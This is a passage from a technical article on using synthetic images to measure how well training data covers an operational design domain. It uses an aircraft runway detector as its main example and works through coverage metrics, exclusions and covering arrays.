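# Using synthetic images to measure how well training data covers an operational design domain

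## What it means for images to cover an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed a machine-learning system for, such as a range of distances, kinds of weather and times of day. The term comes from the car industry, where the engineering body SAE introduced it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation, and aviation has since adopted it. If a system works from camera images, its developer has to show that the training and test images cover the conditions in the ODD. Real photographs rarely do, so developers turn to computer-generated or computer-altered images. People use "coverage" in several senses, and what these images can prove depends on which one is meant.

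### The ODD of a runway camera

Camera-based landing is a useful example because several groups have specified its ODD in numbers. A camera in the aircraft's nose points ahead during the approach, and software uses its images to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, divide this task into three stages. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation converts the corners into the aircraft's position and attitude (its tilt and heading). Their paper concentrates on the first stage.

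They begin with an approach cone, the region an aircraft occupies in a normal landing, and describe it with six parameters: distance and two path angles for position, and yaw, pitch and roll for attitude. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) later revised the cone for a new version of LARD, an open dataset of runway images. They judged that the old cone produced unrealistic landings, and they also wanted to include airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

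| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 0.15 to 5.6 km) | 0.28 to 6 km |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | ±24° beyond 2.5 km, ±18.5° nearer |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | ±30° beyond 4.5 km, ±15° from 4.5 to 2.5 km, ±10° nearer |

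The two papers measure distance from slightly different points on the runway. Besides the numeric limits, the 2024 version requires that the runway have the standard stripes at its threshold, that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway, and that nothing hide any part of that runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses the same landing task, adds requirements for clear daylight and no adverse weather.

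The meaning of a coverage figure depends on how the ODD is defined. For example, an image taken 3 km out at a yaw of 15° lies outside the older cone but inside the newer one. A set of sunny images can fully cover a fair-weather ODD without including any fog. Bougacha and colleagues kept the fair-weather restriction partly because some of their image sources cannot show night or bad weather, so the available tools influenced the ODD as well as the data.

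The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine-learning applications defines the *operational domain* as the operating conditions for which engineers designed the complete system. The *operational design domain* refines these conditions for the machine-learning component alone. It specifies a set of operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them. In the newer cone, for example, the permitted roll shrinks as the aircraft nears the runway.

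One of EASA's use cases, a visual landing system from the company Daedalean, shows why the agency wants both levels. The system's operational domain includes altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The neural network, however, receives only a 512 by 512 pixel image. Weather changes how that image looks, so the ODD adds brightness and contrast. A parameter's range may also be narrower in the ODD than in the operational domain or, in exceptional cases, wider.

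Cappi and colleagues first describe the ODD as the infinite set of all images that a camera could see while landing at an extremely large set of airports. They call this description unexploitable, which seems right, since nobody can check a dataset against an infinite set. Developers therefore describe the set with a limited number of parameters, which leave something out, and check the dataset against those.

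### Completeness and representativeness

EASA asks that a dataset be *complete* and *representative* with respect to an ODD. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD. The developer specifies what counts as sufficient in its own data requirements and must defend that choice. A dataset is representative if its key characteristics follow a distribution similar to that of the inputs the system will receive.

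An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose an ODD has only two parameters, light (day or dusk) and runway surface (dry or wet), which give four combinations, or cells. Suppose also that the developer knows from flight records how often each cell occurs, and that there are two datasets of 100 images each.

| Cell | Share of approaches | Images in dataset A | Images in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
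| Day, dry | 80% | 25 | 80 |
| Day, wet | 15% | 25 | 15 |
| Dusk, dry | 4.5% | 25 | 5 |
| Dusk, wet | 0.5% | 25 | 0 |

Dataset A is complete, at least if 25 images per cell are enough, but it is far from representative. Wet runways at dusk make up a quarter of its images but only one in two hundred approaches in service. Dataset B matches the real proportions about as closely as 100 images can, and no standard goodness-of-fit test would reject it, but it has no images of a wet runway at dusk. Even a careful developer could miss this cell, because the chance that 100 randomly drawn approaches don't include it is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. The developer would need to draw roughly 600 approaches to bring that chance below 5%, and a real ODD has many rarer cells.

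### Training, validation and test images

Developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to determine the model's weights, and the validation set to compare versions during development and choose settings such as the learning rate. They don't use the test set during development, only for the final measure of performance.

Representativeness matters most in the test set. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), guidelines from an industrial working group on certification, requires the test set to be representative because testing on the wrong mixture of conditions gives the wrong estimate of performance in service. It does not strictly require this of training data, so developers may deliberately include a larger share of difficult or critical situations, such as take-off and landing, than the system will meet. Training data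 must still cover the domain as far as possible. EASA is stricter and asks developers to consider both representativeness and coverage in the training, validation and test sets.

The reason for wanting coverage in the training set is fairly intuitive: a network derives its behaviour from examples, and where it had none there is little ground for predicting what it will do. For the test set the reason is that an average can hide a failure. The 2020 guidelines of Cappi and colleagues include a formula that makes this visible. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate p satisfies

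p ≤ p̂ + √((2p̂/n) · ln(1/δ)) + (2/n) · ln(1/δ),

where n is the number of test images, p̂ is the error rate on them, and δ is the risk of being wrong that the developer accepts. The formula holds if the images are independent draws from the distribution of conditions in service.

Suppose a runway detector makes no mistakes on 100 such images. Then p̂ is zero, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is 2/100 × ln 20, or about 6%. Wet runways at dusk account for 0.5% of approaches in the example above, so the detector could miss every one of them and still be well within the bound. If it makes no mistakes on some 1,200 images, the bound falls to 0.5%, but it could still miss every runway in that cell. To measure performance there, a developer has to test the cell separately, using images of it. The guidelines allow such extra tests of difficult situations alongside the representative ones.

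The sets must also be independent of each other, which makes coverage harder to achieve. If the same runway appears in training and test, the network may score well only because it has memorised the surroundings. Bougacha and colleagues therefore assign about half of their airports to training and the other half to testing, so each half has to cover the ODD on its own.

### Why real images fall short, and what synthetic ones are for

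Flights cost money, and some conditions are too dangerous to seek out. *Filling the Gaps* (Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues, 2024), a study from the German Aerospace Center, gives as examples close encounters with other aircraft and flights near high-voltage lines or forest fires. Real runway images can be scarce. The test set of *LARD* (2023), the first version of the dataset, has just 103 hand-labelled pictures from real landings, on 38 runways at 36 airports. Dividing each of the six cone parameters into only three ranges gives 729 cells. Even if no two pictures fell in the same cell, 103 pictures would reach only 14% of them, without counting light or weather. The second version contains around 110,000 images, all from virtual globes and flight simulators.

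Cappi and colleagues point to landing videos on YouTube as a ready source of real footage. These videos usually come without the aircraft's position or attitude, so someone has to estimate the distance to the runway from the picture. Conditions can sometimes be recovered afterwards if the time and place of the recording are known. The appendix to the *Dataset Definition Standard* suggests using meteorological data for fog and rain, and astronomical tables for the height of the sun. An image that nobody can assign to a cell may still be useful for training, but it can't be included when counting which cells are covered.

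EASA's concept paper defines a *synthetic image* narrowly, as one that comes from a simulation or an algorithm and stands in for real-world data. An earlier report by EASA and Daedalean, which Rüter and colleagues follow, also includes any image from the real sensor that has gone through a processing step the system in service doesn't use. Under this wider definition, a simulator's view of a runway and a photograph that a developer has darkened to imitate dusk are both synthetic. If the aircraft's own software brightens every frame, applying the same brightening to training images does not make them synthetic. The wider definition is better for assessing coverage because it groups the darkened photograph with the simulated view, and in both someone created the condition rather than photographing it as it occurred.

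The main attraction of synthetic images is that their conditions are recorded from the start. For every image in the second LARD dataset, a scenario file sets the airport, runway, position, attitude, date and time before the image is rendered. However, according to Bougacha and colleagues, virtual globes such as Google Earth cannot simulate clouds or changing weather and offer little for night scenes. Recent flight simulators can control both weather and lighting.

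Developers use synthetic images in two ways. A *probe* is an image made for a known cell to check whether the training set covers that cell or a trained model can handle it. For example, a developer might generate an image of a wet runway at dusk from 2 km away, then check whether the training set contains anything similar or whether the detector finds the runway. *Filler* is synthetic images that the developer adds to the training set because real ones are missing. Rüter and colleagues study filler for a drone that must detect people on the ground from 4 to 103 m up. They use real images from below 70 m, generate images for greater heights, and keep 588 real images from above 70 m for testing.

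A synthetic image used as a probe gives information about the training set without changing it, while one used as filler is added to the training set and may or may not improve it. The same image should not be used for both, because a model's success on an image it trained on is weak evidence that it can handle the condition shown. The 2020 guidelines of Cappi and colleagues have a related rule that an altered image must stay in the same set as its original. Both uses can also be affected by the domain gap, the difference between synthetic and real images that makes a model behave differently on the two.

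### Three meanings of coverage

A developer who reports that images "cover the ODD" most often means that the dataset has at least one image, or some minimum number, for each combination of listed parameter values. EASA describes a check of this type, which divides the parameter space into boxes and counts the data in each. The result is easy to audit, but it depends entirely on which parameters and values are listed.

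Coverage can also refer to whether the dataset contains the variety of appearances that the camera will capture. EASA warns that parameters alone may be too shallow a description of images, and notes that nobody can codify every possible background. For example, a developer could cover all the listed geometry by rendering every cell of the approach cone at Toulouse airport, but the images would show the surroundings of only one airport. In service, the system may then receive what EASA calls a *novelty*, an input that lies inside the ODD on every listed parameter but that one further parameter would have placed outside. A runway with badly worn stripes would be a novelty if the ODD had no parameter for wear.

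Finally, coverage can refer to the conditions in which the trained model performs well enough. This is a measure of the model, and the images are only a means of testing it. A detector may work in a cell that had no training images because neighbouring cells look much the same. It may also fail in a cell with thousands of training images because low sun washes out the markings. EASA lets developers respond to weak performance by restricting the ODD to the area where the model meets its requirements. If a detector fails in haze, developers can therefore add images of haze or exclude haze from the ODD. Excluding haze can raise the coverage percentage without any new images.

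Synthetic images affect these quantities very unequally. A developer who renders one picture for an empty cell has filled that cell in the count of listed conditions, whatever the picture looks like. Testing is needed to find out whether the picture resembles what the camera would see in those conditions and whether the model now works in them, because the count measures neither.

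## Turning the operating conditions into parameters that can be counted

An ODD usually starts as a written description, such as "landings at large airports in fair weather". To count the conditions that the data covers, engineers have to turn that description into parameters, each with a finite number of values. Each combination of values is a cell. If the parameters and their values leave out a condition, the count can't show that the data lacks it, however many images the developer collects.

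### From landing limits to image properties

Cappi and colleagues start with conditions on the aircraft and work down to conditions on the image. Their first ODD contains only the approach cone. They then narrow it, more for engineering reasons than for reasons to do with landing. An ordinary object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so the aircraft has to be in the cone of only one runway. They also require clear daylight because of the limits of Google Earth Studio, their image source at the time. They note that restrictions like these have to be negotiated with the designers of the whole system.

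The limits on position and attitude still say nothing about what the network receives, which is an image. Cappi and colleagues translate them by projecting the runway's corners into the camera's view. One matrix converts the corners' real-world positions into positions relative to the camera, and a second projects these onto the image. In the simplest case, an object of width W at distance d has a width in the image of

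w = f · W / d,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. An example scenario from Bougacha and colleagues has images 1,024 pixels wide and a 60° field of view, which gives f = 512 / tan 30°, or about 887. A runway 45 m wide then takes up about 7 pixels at 6 km, 13 at 3 km, 40 at 1 km and 143 at 280 m. A yaw of 24° moves the runway about 395 pixels sideways, out of the 512 between the centre and the edge.

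Equal changes in distance therefore change the image by very different amounts. Going from 6 km to 5 km widens the runway by little more than a pixel, while going from 1 km to 500 m widens it by 40 pixels. Different flight conditions can also look similar. Raising the nose by 1° or flying a 1° steeper path moves the runway down about 15 pixels, although the steeper path also makes it look longer.

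Geometry leaves out most of what a picture shows, so Cappi and colleagues also ask experts which visible features matter. They sort these into four groups:

- *Primary concepts* are features without which the object would not be a runway, such as its four-sided outline and main markings.
- *Secondary concepts* help a person to recognise a runway but may be absent, such as a control tower or tyre marks.
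- *Tertiary concepts* should make no difference, such as the colour of the grass or a mountain behind the airport.
- *Quaternary concepts* count against a detection. Cars and a central divider, for example, suggest a highway.

If a trained network relies on a tertiary concept, they treat this as a bias to remove, possibly by changing the training data. Grass colour may therefore belong among the parameters because it is irrelevant to the task. If a dataset contains only green surroundings, training on it does not correct a network that relies on them.

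Finally, they write four data quality requirements and apply them to LARD.

| Requirement | Check on LARD | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability: the images come from an appropriate source | Comparison of synthetic images with real camera images | Future work |
| Completeness | Plots of aircraft positions and a world map of airports | Training positions span the cone |
| Representativeness | Comparison of runway position, shape and size in the training and test sets | Broadly similar, but few images with a large, close runway |
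| Accuracy: the labels are correct | Automatic projection of the runway's corners | The projection method meets the requirement |

The third check would miss a bias that the training and test sets share, because Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set represents the ODD faithfully and compare the training set with it. They also had no distances for the real images, so they used the time left until landing instead.

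A plot can also mislead about completeness, because some points can span a region while many others lie outside it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports that only 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 training images, or about 64%, were inside the cone. The researchers removed the other 4,344 before training. They could not check the images for clear daylight and good weather, because LARD's metadata do not describe weather or lighting.

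### From a list of parameters to a list of cells

Aviation engineers and car makers tend to start this work differently. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023) define an ODD through parameters and kinds of data, and contrast this with the scenario-based practice for road vehicles. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) proposes a scenario-based process for cars and drones, where a scenario combines the vehicle's own motion, the other traffic and the surroundings. Engineers describe the ODD in ordinary language, identify its dimensions, formally specify the possible scenarios, compare a dataset with them, and remove or add data.

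Both routes produce too many combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) describes four steps for reducing them to a manageable number before counting coverage.

Engineers begin by *grouping* parameters that describe much the same thing. For instance, they can combine the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter. Grouping comes first because it changes which parameters exist, which affects all the later choices. It can also hide differences that matter for safety, so Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting a group again to check for new dangerous behaviour.

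The next step is to work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies are deterministic because they follow from physics or geometry, and engineers can write them as exact rules. Others are statistical, and engineers have to estimate them from data. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example that summer is generally warmer than winter, though the season doesn't rule out any particular temperature. For automatic trains, he proposes specifying how common each value is on its own and describing the dependencies as functions. An algorithm then computes the joint probabilities from both. A table of conditional probabilities for every combination would soon become impossible to maintain.

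Only a deterministic dependency can show that a cell is impossible, whereas a statistical one can show that it is rare. Stefani and colleagues assume that the developer has to cover every cell regardless of its likelihood, so a rare cell stays on the list unless its probability is negligible and the certification authority agrees to drop it. They also warn that two conditions may occur together in the data without one causing the other, which makes the correlation a poor basis for a constraint.

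In the third step, engineers use these findings to define *exclusions*, which remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. They keep any combinations they are unsure about. Rabe gives an example from road traffic, where a car should not cross the path of another on a two-lane highway.

Last, engineers divide each continuous parameter into *bins*, with narrower ones where a small change matters more for safety. Stefani and colleagues call this importance *criticality* and require the developer to define it in advance. Their method handles parameters that are continuous or naturally ordered. Time of day, for example, can become a range of light levels. They leave purely categorical parameters for separate treatment.

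### The collision-avoidance case

Stefani and colleagues try the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes near. The system uses five state variables and no images.

| Variable | Range | Initial bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
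| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Most of the reduction comes from the two variables they cut to a single bin each. They assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they disregard the previous advisory because it is used to keep the advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft.

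Two exclusions then follow from the remaining geometry. If the other aircraft flies level, the two can approach each other vertically at no more than 3,200 ft/min. With τ as the time to closest approach, a near-collision (a vertical gap of at most 100 ft) is possible only if the present gap is no larger than

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min · τ).

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is about 633 ft, which excludes the larger gaps. At about 26 seconds, it reaches 1,500 ft and no longer excludes anything. The second exclusion removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two exclusions reduce the number of combinations by 60.2%, from 192,000 to 76,416.

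The case demonstrates exclusions fairly well but shows little about the other steps, because there was nothing to group and no statistical dependency to estimate. Stefani and colleagues also assumed the same criticality throughout each range, so all the bins of a variable are equally wide. They used expert judgement to choose 30 ft for altitude, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. They call the study a proof of concept. The same approach would be harder to apply to a camera system, because many of its conditions are categories and physics rarely sets such a clear limit on what can matter.

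### A runway example with 120 cells

An invented ODD for a runway detector shows how the steps apply to images. It has four parameters and leaves out the angles of the approach cone to keep the example small.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.28–1 km, 1–2 km, 2–3 km, 3–6 km | 4 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | clear, haze, rain, snow | 4 |
| Runway surface | dry, wet, snow-covered | 3 |

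Multiplying these gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 cells. One of them is a wet runway at night, in rain, 2 to 3 km away.

The developer has already grouped some conditions. "Rain" includes both drizzle and downpours, and "dusk" covers morning and evening twilight. The farthest distance band is the widest, since an extra kilometre changes the image least there. Light has a natural order, and the developer could define it by measured brightness or the height of the sun. Weather is harder to order because haze, rain and snow all reduce visibility, but falling snow doesn't look like very dense haze. The developer therefore treats each as a separate category.

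Weather and surface depend on each other. The developer assumes that a runway cannot be dry while rain or snow is falling on it, and excludes those two pairs. Each pair occurs with four distances and three kinds of light, so the exclusion removes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 cells and leaves 120 admissible ones. The developer has to keep unusual pairs that can occur, such as a wet runway under a clear sky after a shower, or rain falling on snow that has not yet melted.

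### Omitted parameters

The runway example has no parameter for the direction of the sun. Suppose the detector fails when a low sun shines straight into the camera, and all 120 cells contain only images taken with the sun behind the aircraft. The developer would find no gap. Sunlight might matter in the cells with day or dusk and clear or hazy weather, of which there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48. The developer could reveal the gap by dividing each of these into "sun ahead" and "sun elsewhere". The total would rise to 168 cells, and the 48 "sun ahead" cells would be empty.

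In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed factors they had found relevant to automated vehicles and warned that any such list was unlikely to be complete. A checklist in the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* includes some items that a developer thinking only about the image could easily forget, such as differences between countries, how current the infrastructure information is, and rare but expected events like a police traffic stop.

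Another approach is to start from what could go wrong. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for an automated parking system. It first draws a graph that links each of the system's abilities, such as detecting objects, to the outside conditions that affect it, which gives broad classes of conditions. It then uses fault-tree analysis, which traces a hazard back to its causes, to find measurable attributes within each class, such as rain intensity or fog density. For the runway detector, an engineer could start from "the detector misses the runway" and ask what would make the markings invisible. Low sun, worn paint and reflections from standing water are obvious answers. I expect this to catch more than a general checklist, though it still depends on someone thinking of the cause.

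Developers can also leave conditions out of an ODD deliberately. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) allows specifications to ignore some attributes of the real environment, but points out that the developer then has to add assumptions about them. OpenODD, the automotive standards association ASAM's format for writing ODDs, offers two such assumptions, described in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025). In restrictive mode, the ODD excludes anything the developer has not specified, while in permissive mode it includes it. The runway example's list of weather doesn't include fog, so fog is outside the ODD in restrictive mode. In permissive mode, fog is inside the ODD but has no cell. The count is 120 in both modes, but in permissive mode the developer is claiming that the detector works in fog without having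 to show any images of it.

The restrictive reading is safer for an unlisted value like fog, but it doesn't work for the sun's direction. The developer can't exclude that parameter, because every daytime approach has a sun direction, and must either divide it into values or argue that it makes no difference.

### Bins that are too wide

A parameter can hide a gap in the data if its values are too coarse. Between sunset and the end of civil twilight, when the sun is 6° below the horizon, the light on the ground falls by a factor of roughly 100. In the runway example, this whole period counts as "dusk", so a single picture taken just after sunset would fill the cell.

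Narrower bins greatly increase the number of cells. With six ranges per parameter instead of three, the approach cone's 729 cells become 46,656. Wiesbrock decides when to stop refining by using what he calls a uniformity hypothesis, which in software testing usually means the assumption that a system treats all the inputs in a class alike. A developer can test this assumption for dusk by splitting it into early and late dusk and comparing the detector's error rates. If they differ clearly, the bin was too wide. The test requires a trained detector and enough images from both halves, so the first set of bins is bound to be partly guesswork.

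Even when bins are well chosen, the image may not change noticeably at their edges. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same aircraft position could fall inside the approach cone with one image source and outside it with another, because the sources place the runway a few metres apart. Rolling the aircraft can also change its yaw relative to the runway. They therefore added an *Extended ODD* for values beyond the normal limits but within twice those limits. In one experiment, a detector trained to find runways only inside the normal ODD still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways in this outer band. Detection evidently didn't stop at the ODD boundary, and there is no reason to expect performance to change abruptly at the edge of a cell either.

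### Exclusions that hide a hazard

Wrongly excluding a cell is worse than leaving it empty, because exclusion permanently removes it from the list and hides the gap. In the collision-avoidance case, the recorded simulations had reached 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, but only 2,001 of these were among the 76,416 that remained after the exclusions. The other 4,454 were excluded even though they had occurred in the simulations. Stefani and colleagues removed them because they judged them harmless, which requires a stronger argument than claiming they are rare.

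Their argument depends on the other aircraft flying level. Suppose it is 900 ft above or below ten seconds before the closest approach. The limit is 633 ft, so the cell is excluded. Stefani and colleagues say that the closing speed must include both aircraft if the other one can also climb or descend. At 3,200 ft/min each, the limit rises to about 1,167 ft, and a near-collision becomes possible. The exclusion is sound for the encounters they consider, but a developer who allowed the other aircraft to manoeuvre and kept the shorter list would miss real conflicts.

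The runway example has a similar weakness. Rain can fall between the aircraft and a runway that is still dry, and in very cold air, light snow can blow across a runway without covering it. The camera would then capture a dry surface through rain or snow, a combination the developer excluded. The total of 120 is therefore correct only if the developer defines "weather" as conditions at the runway and treats blowing snow as outside the ODD. The developer should record both assumptions next to the exclusion so that an assessor can question them.

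### Deriving the domain from recorded data

If experts are likely to forget parameters or misjudge how they depend on each other, it is tempting to let recorded data define the ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, have developed a method for this. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each recorded state, with a value of 1 at that state and lower values farther away, and combine these into a single score:

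α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

A state x belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out records to choose the threshold so that the ODD excludes about one valid state in ten. They can also mark known states as outside the ODD, and the method then narrows the nearby functions until those states score below the threshold.

The main advantage is that the resulting region can have holes. A simpler method draws the tightest convex boundary around all the data and includes everything inside it. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the VerticalCAS data, the convex boundary still included 55% of test points from that region, compared with 4% for their method. Marking the region's recorded states as outside reduced their method's figure to about 0.6%.

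They also compared the derived ODD with the known one, using 622,110 recorded states for VerticalCAS and 385,925 for its horizontal counterpart. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD were actually inside it. However, at the chosen threshold the method recognised only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either ODD.

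That result points to a circularity, because data used to define an ODD will cover it almost by construction. In the runway example, an archive might contain only daytime approaches in clear or hazy weather, at every distance and on every surface. These make up 4 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 24 cells. The archive covers 100% of an ODD derived from it, but only 24 of the 120 cells in the written ODD, or 20%. If the archive consists of synthetic images, the derived ODD mostly describes the settings that someone chose in the image generator.

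Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an ODD built from recorded data leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded and includes any unsafe ones that were recorded. They intend the method to support experts' work, especially where experts know little. A developer can avoid the circularity by writing the ODD first and using the records to check it. If the records contain a state that the ODD excludes, such as a dry runway seen through rain, either the record or the exclusion is wrong.

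## Counting which conditions a dataset covers

With a list of admissible cells, a developer can assign each image to its cell and count the images in each. This requires only the image's recorded conditions, such as "dusk, rain, wet runway, 2 to 3 km away", not its pixels. The counts are easy to produce and audit, but they are only as accurate as the records.

### Recording the conditions of real images

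The conditions in a rendered image are known from the settings used to render it, but someone has to work out the conditions in a real image. If the aircraft carries instruments, its flight log gives position and attitude, and the developer matches these to each frame by time. An airliner on approach covers about 70 m every second, so a two-second difference between the camera's clock and the log's makes every distance wrong by about 140 m. The developer can get the lighting from astronomical tables and the weather from archived reports, though a report describes the airfield at one moment, which may be half an hour before the picture was taken. Often nobody recorded whether the runway was wet, so a person or a classifier has to judge it from the image.

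Automatic tagging can be fairly crude. In 2020, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues measured coverage in two public driving datasets that lacked detailed records (*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*). They instead used the datasets' segmentation maps, which label every pixel with its object type, and set a threshold of 50 pixels for deciding whether an image contained an object. A patch about seven pixels square is enough, so a truck on the horizon counts as much as one directly ahead.

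Tagging errors tend to inflate coverage, because common cells hold many images and a few mislabelled ones are enough to fill a rare cell. Suppose the developer of the runway detector with 120 admissible cells has real images only for daytime, in clear or hazy weather, on dry or wet runways, at all four distances, which makes 4 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. Suppose also that each cell has 100 images, and the tagger wrongly labels one runway in a hundred as snow-covered. Each combination of distance and weather has 200 images, so the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. About seven of the eight cells for a snow-covered runway in clear or hazy daylight would then seem to contain images, and the count would rise from 16 cells to about 23.

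The developer can catch these errors with little work by checking the images in the rarest cells by hand, since there are only about 16 of them in this example. The opposite error, tagging a snow-covered runway as wet, makes a filled cell look empty. This usually creates some unnecessary work for the developer but doesn't hide a gap.

### The share of filled cells

The simplest measure is the cell coverage ratio, which Stefani and colleagues use for their collision-avoidance system:

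r = (admissible cells with at least one data point) / (all admissible cells).

They consider coverage sufficient only if r = 1. Their dataset has 1.97 million rows, but these fill only 3.36% of the combinations before exclusions and 2.62% afterwards. The ratio fell even though the exclusions reduced the number of empty combinations from 185,545 to 74,415. The list of empty combinations is therefore more useful than the ratio for planning further work.

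One image per cell is a low requirement. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, use a measure with a minimum count n. Applied to cells, it becomes

C(n) = (1 / (n · M)) · Σ min(n, N(c)),

where M is the number of admissible cells, N(c) is the number of images in cell c, and the sum runs over all admissible cells. Images beyond the nth in a cell add nothing.

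de Gelder and colleagues count combinations of a traffic scenario and a descriptive tag, such as a car cutting in while another vehicle is on the left. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios from recordings of German motorways and sorted them into ten categories with 18 tags. Every combination occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. It remained at 100% for some groups of tags at n = 100, but fell as n increased further, partly because two of the categories were rare.

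This measure gives partial credit, which can make very different datasets look alike. Coverage is 50% if half the cells are full and half are empty, but also if every cell has half the required images. A developer who reports C(n) should therefore also report the smallest count in any cell.

The choice of n depends on what the developer wants to show. If a detector makes no mistakes on 59 independent images from a cell, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Doing this for all 120 cells would take 7,080 images. Consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so 59 of them provide little more evidence than one. It would be better to count approaches or airports instead of images.

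### Pairs and triples of conditions

There are soon too many cells to fill. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) give an example with 20 conditions of three values each, which make about 3.5 billion cells. However, there are only 1,710 pairs of values from different conditions, and one image can cover 190 of them.

Developers can therefore require every pair or triple of values to appear somewhere in the data, whatever the other conditions are. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define t-way coverage as

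CCₜ = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of t values, each from a different parameter, and Dₜ is the set of those that occur in the dataset. If t is 1, the measure counts single values. If t equals the number of parameters, it is the cell coverage ratio.

For the runway detector, the real images give these results:

| Combinations | Admissible | Covered by real images | Coverage |
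|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Pairs | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| Triples | 154 | 36 | 23% |
| Complete cells | 120 | 16 | 13% |

The four parameters form six groups of two. Distance and weather, for example, have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and the real images cover the eight with clear or hazy weather. Weather and surface have only ten pairs, because the developer excluded a dry runway in rain or snow. The same dataset covers 64% or 13% depending on t, so a coverage percentage means little unless the developer also states t.

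A *covering array* is a set of cells that together contain every admissible combination of t values. For pairs in the runway example, it needs at least 16 cells, because each of the 16 pairs of distance and weather requires a different image. Sixteen are also enough:

| Weather | 0.28–1 km | 1–2 km | 2–3 km | 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | day, dry | dusk, dry | night, wet | dusk, snow-covered |
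| Haze | dusk, wet | day, snow-covered | day, dry | night, dry |
| Rain | night, snow-covered | day, wet | day, snow-covered | dusk, wet |
| Snow | day, wet | night, snow-covered | dusk, wet | day, snow-covered |

These 16 cells cover all 71 pairs, while the 16 cells with real images cover only 28. Cell coverage is 13% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a dataset is well spread or confined to fair weather. The array covers only 64 of the 154 triples, or 42%. For example, it has no image of a wet runway at dusk in clear weather, although it covers each pair in that triple.

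Cheng and colleagues extend this idea to *projection coverage*, which allows different minimum counts for different combinations. To project an image onto two parameters means to ignore all the others. Experts give each value a weight, and the weights of a pair are multiplied to give the number of images it requires. If night has weight 3, rain weight 2 and day weight 1, the developer needs six images of rain at night but only two of rain by day. Coverage is then

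Σ min(images found, images required) / Σ (images required),

summed over all admissible pairs, or over triples if the developer projects onto three parameters. With every weight set to 1, this is ordinary t-way coverage. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with six data points, three parameters of three values each, and a weight of 2 for every value. Coverage is 83% for single values but 17% for pairs.

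Exclusions make the calculation harder. To find the exact cell coverage, a program has to count the cells that satisfy every rule, and no fast general method is known for this. For pair coverage, it only has to check whether each pair can occur in an admissible cell. Cheng and colleagues also have an algorithm that chooses the next image to generate by finding the cell that adds the most missing combinations.

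### Designing and extending a vision dataset

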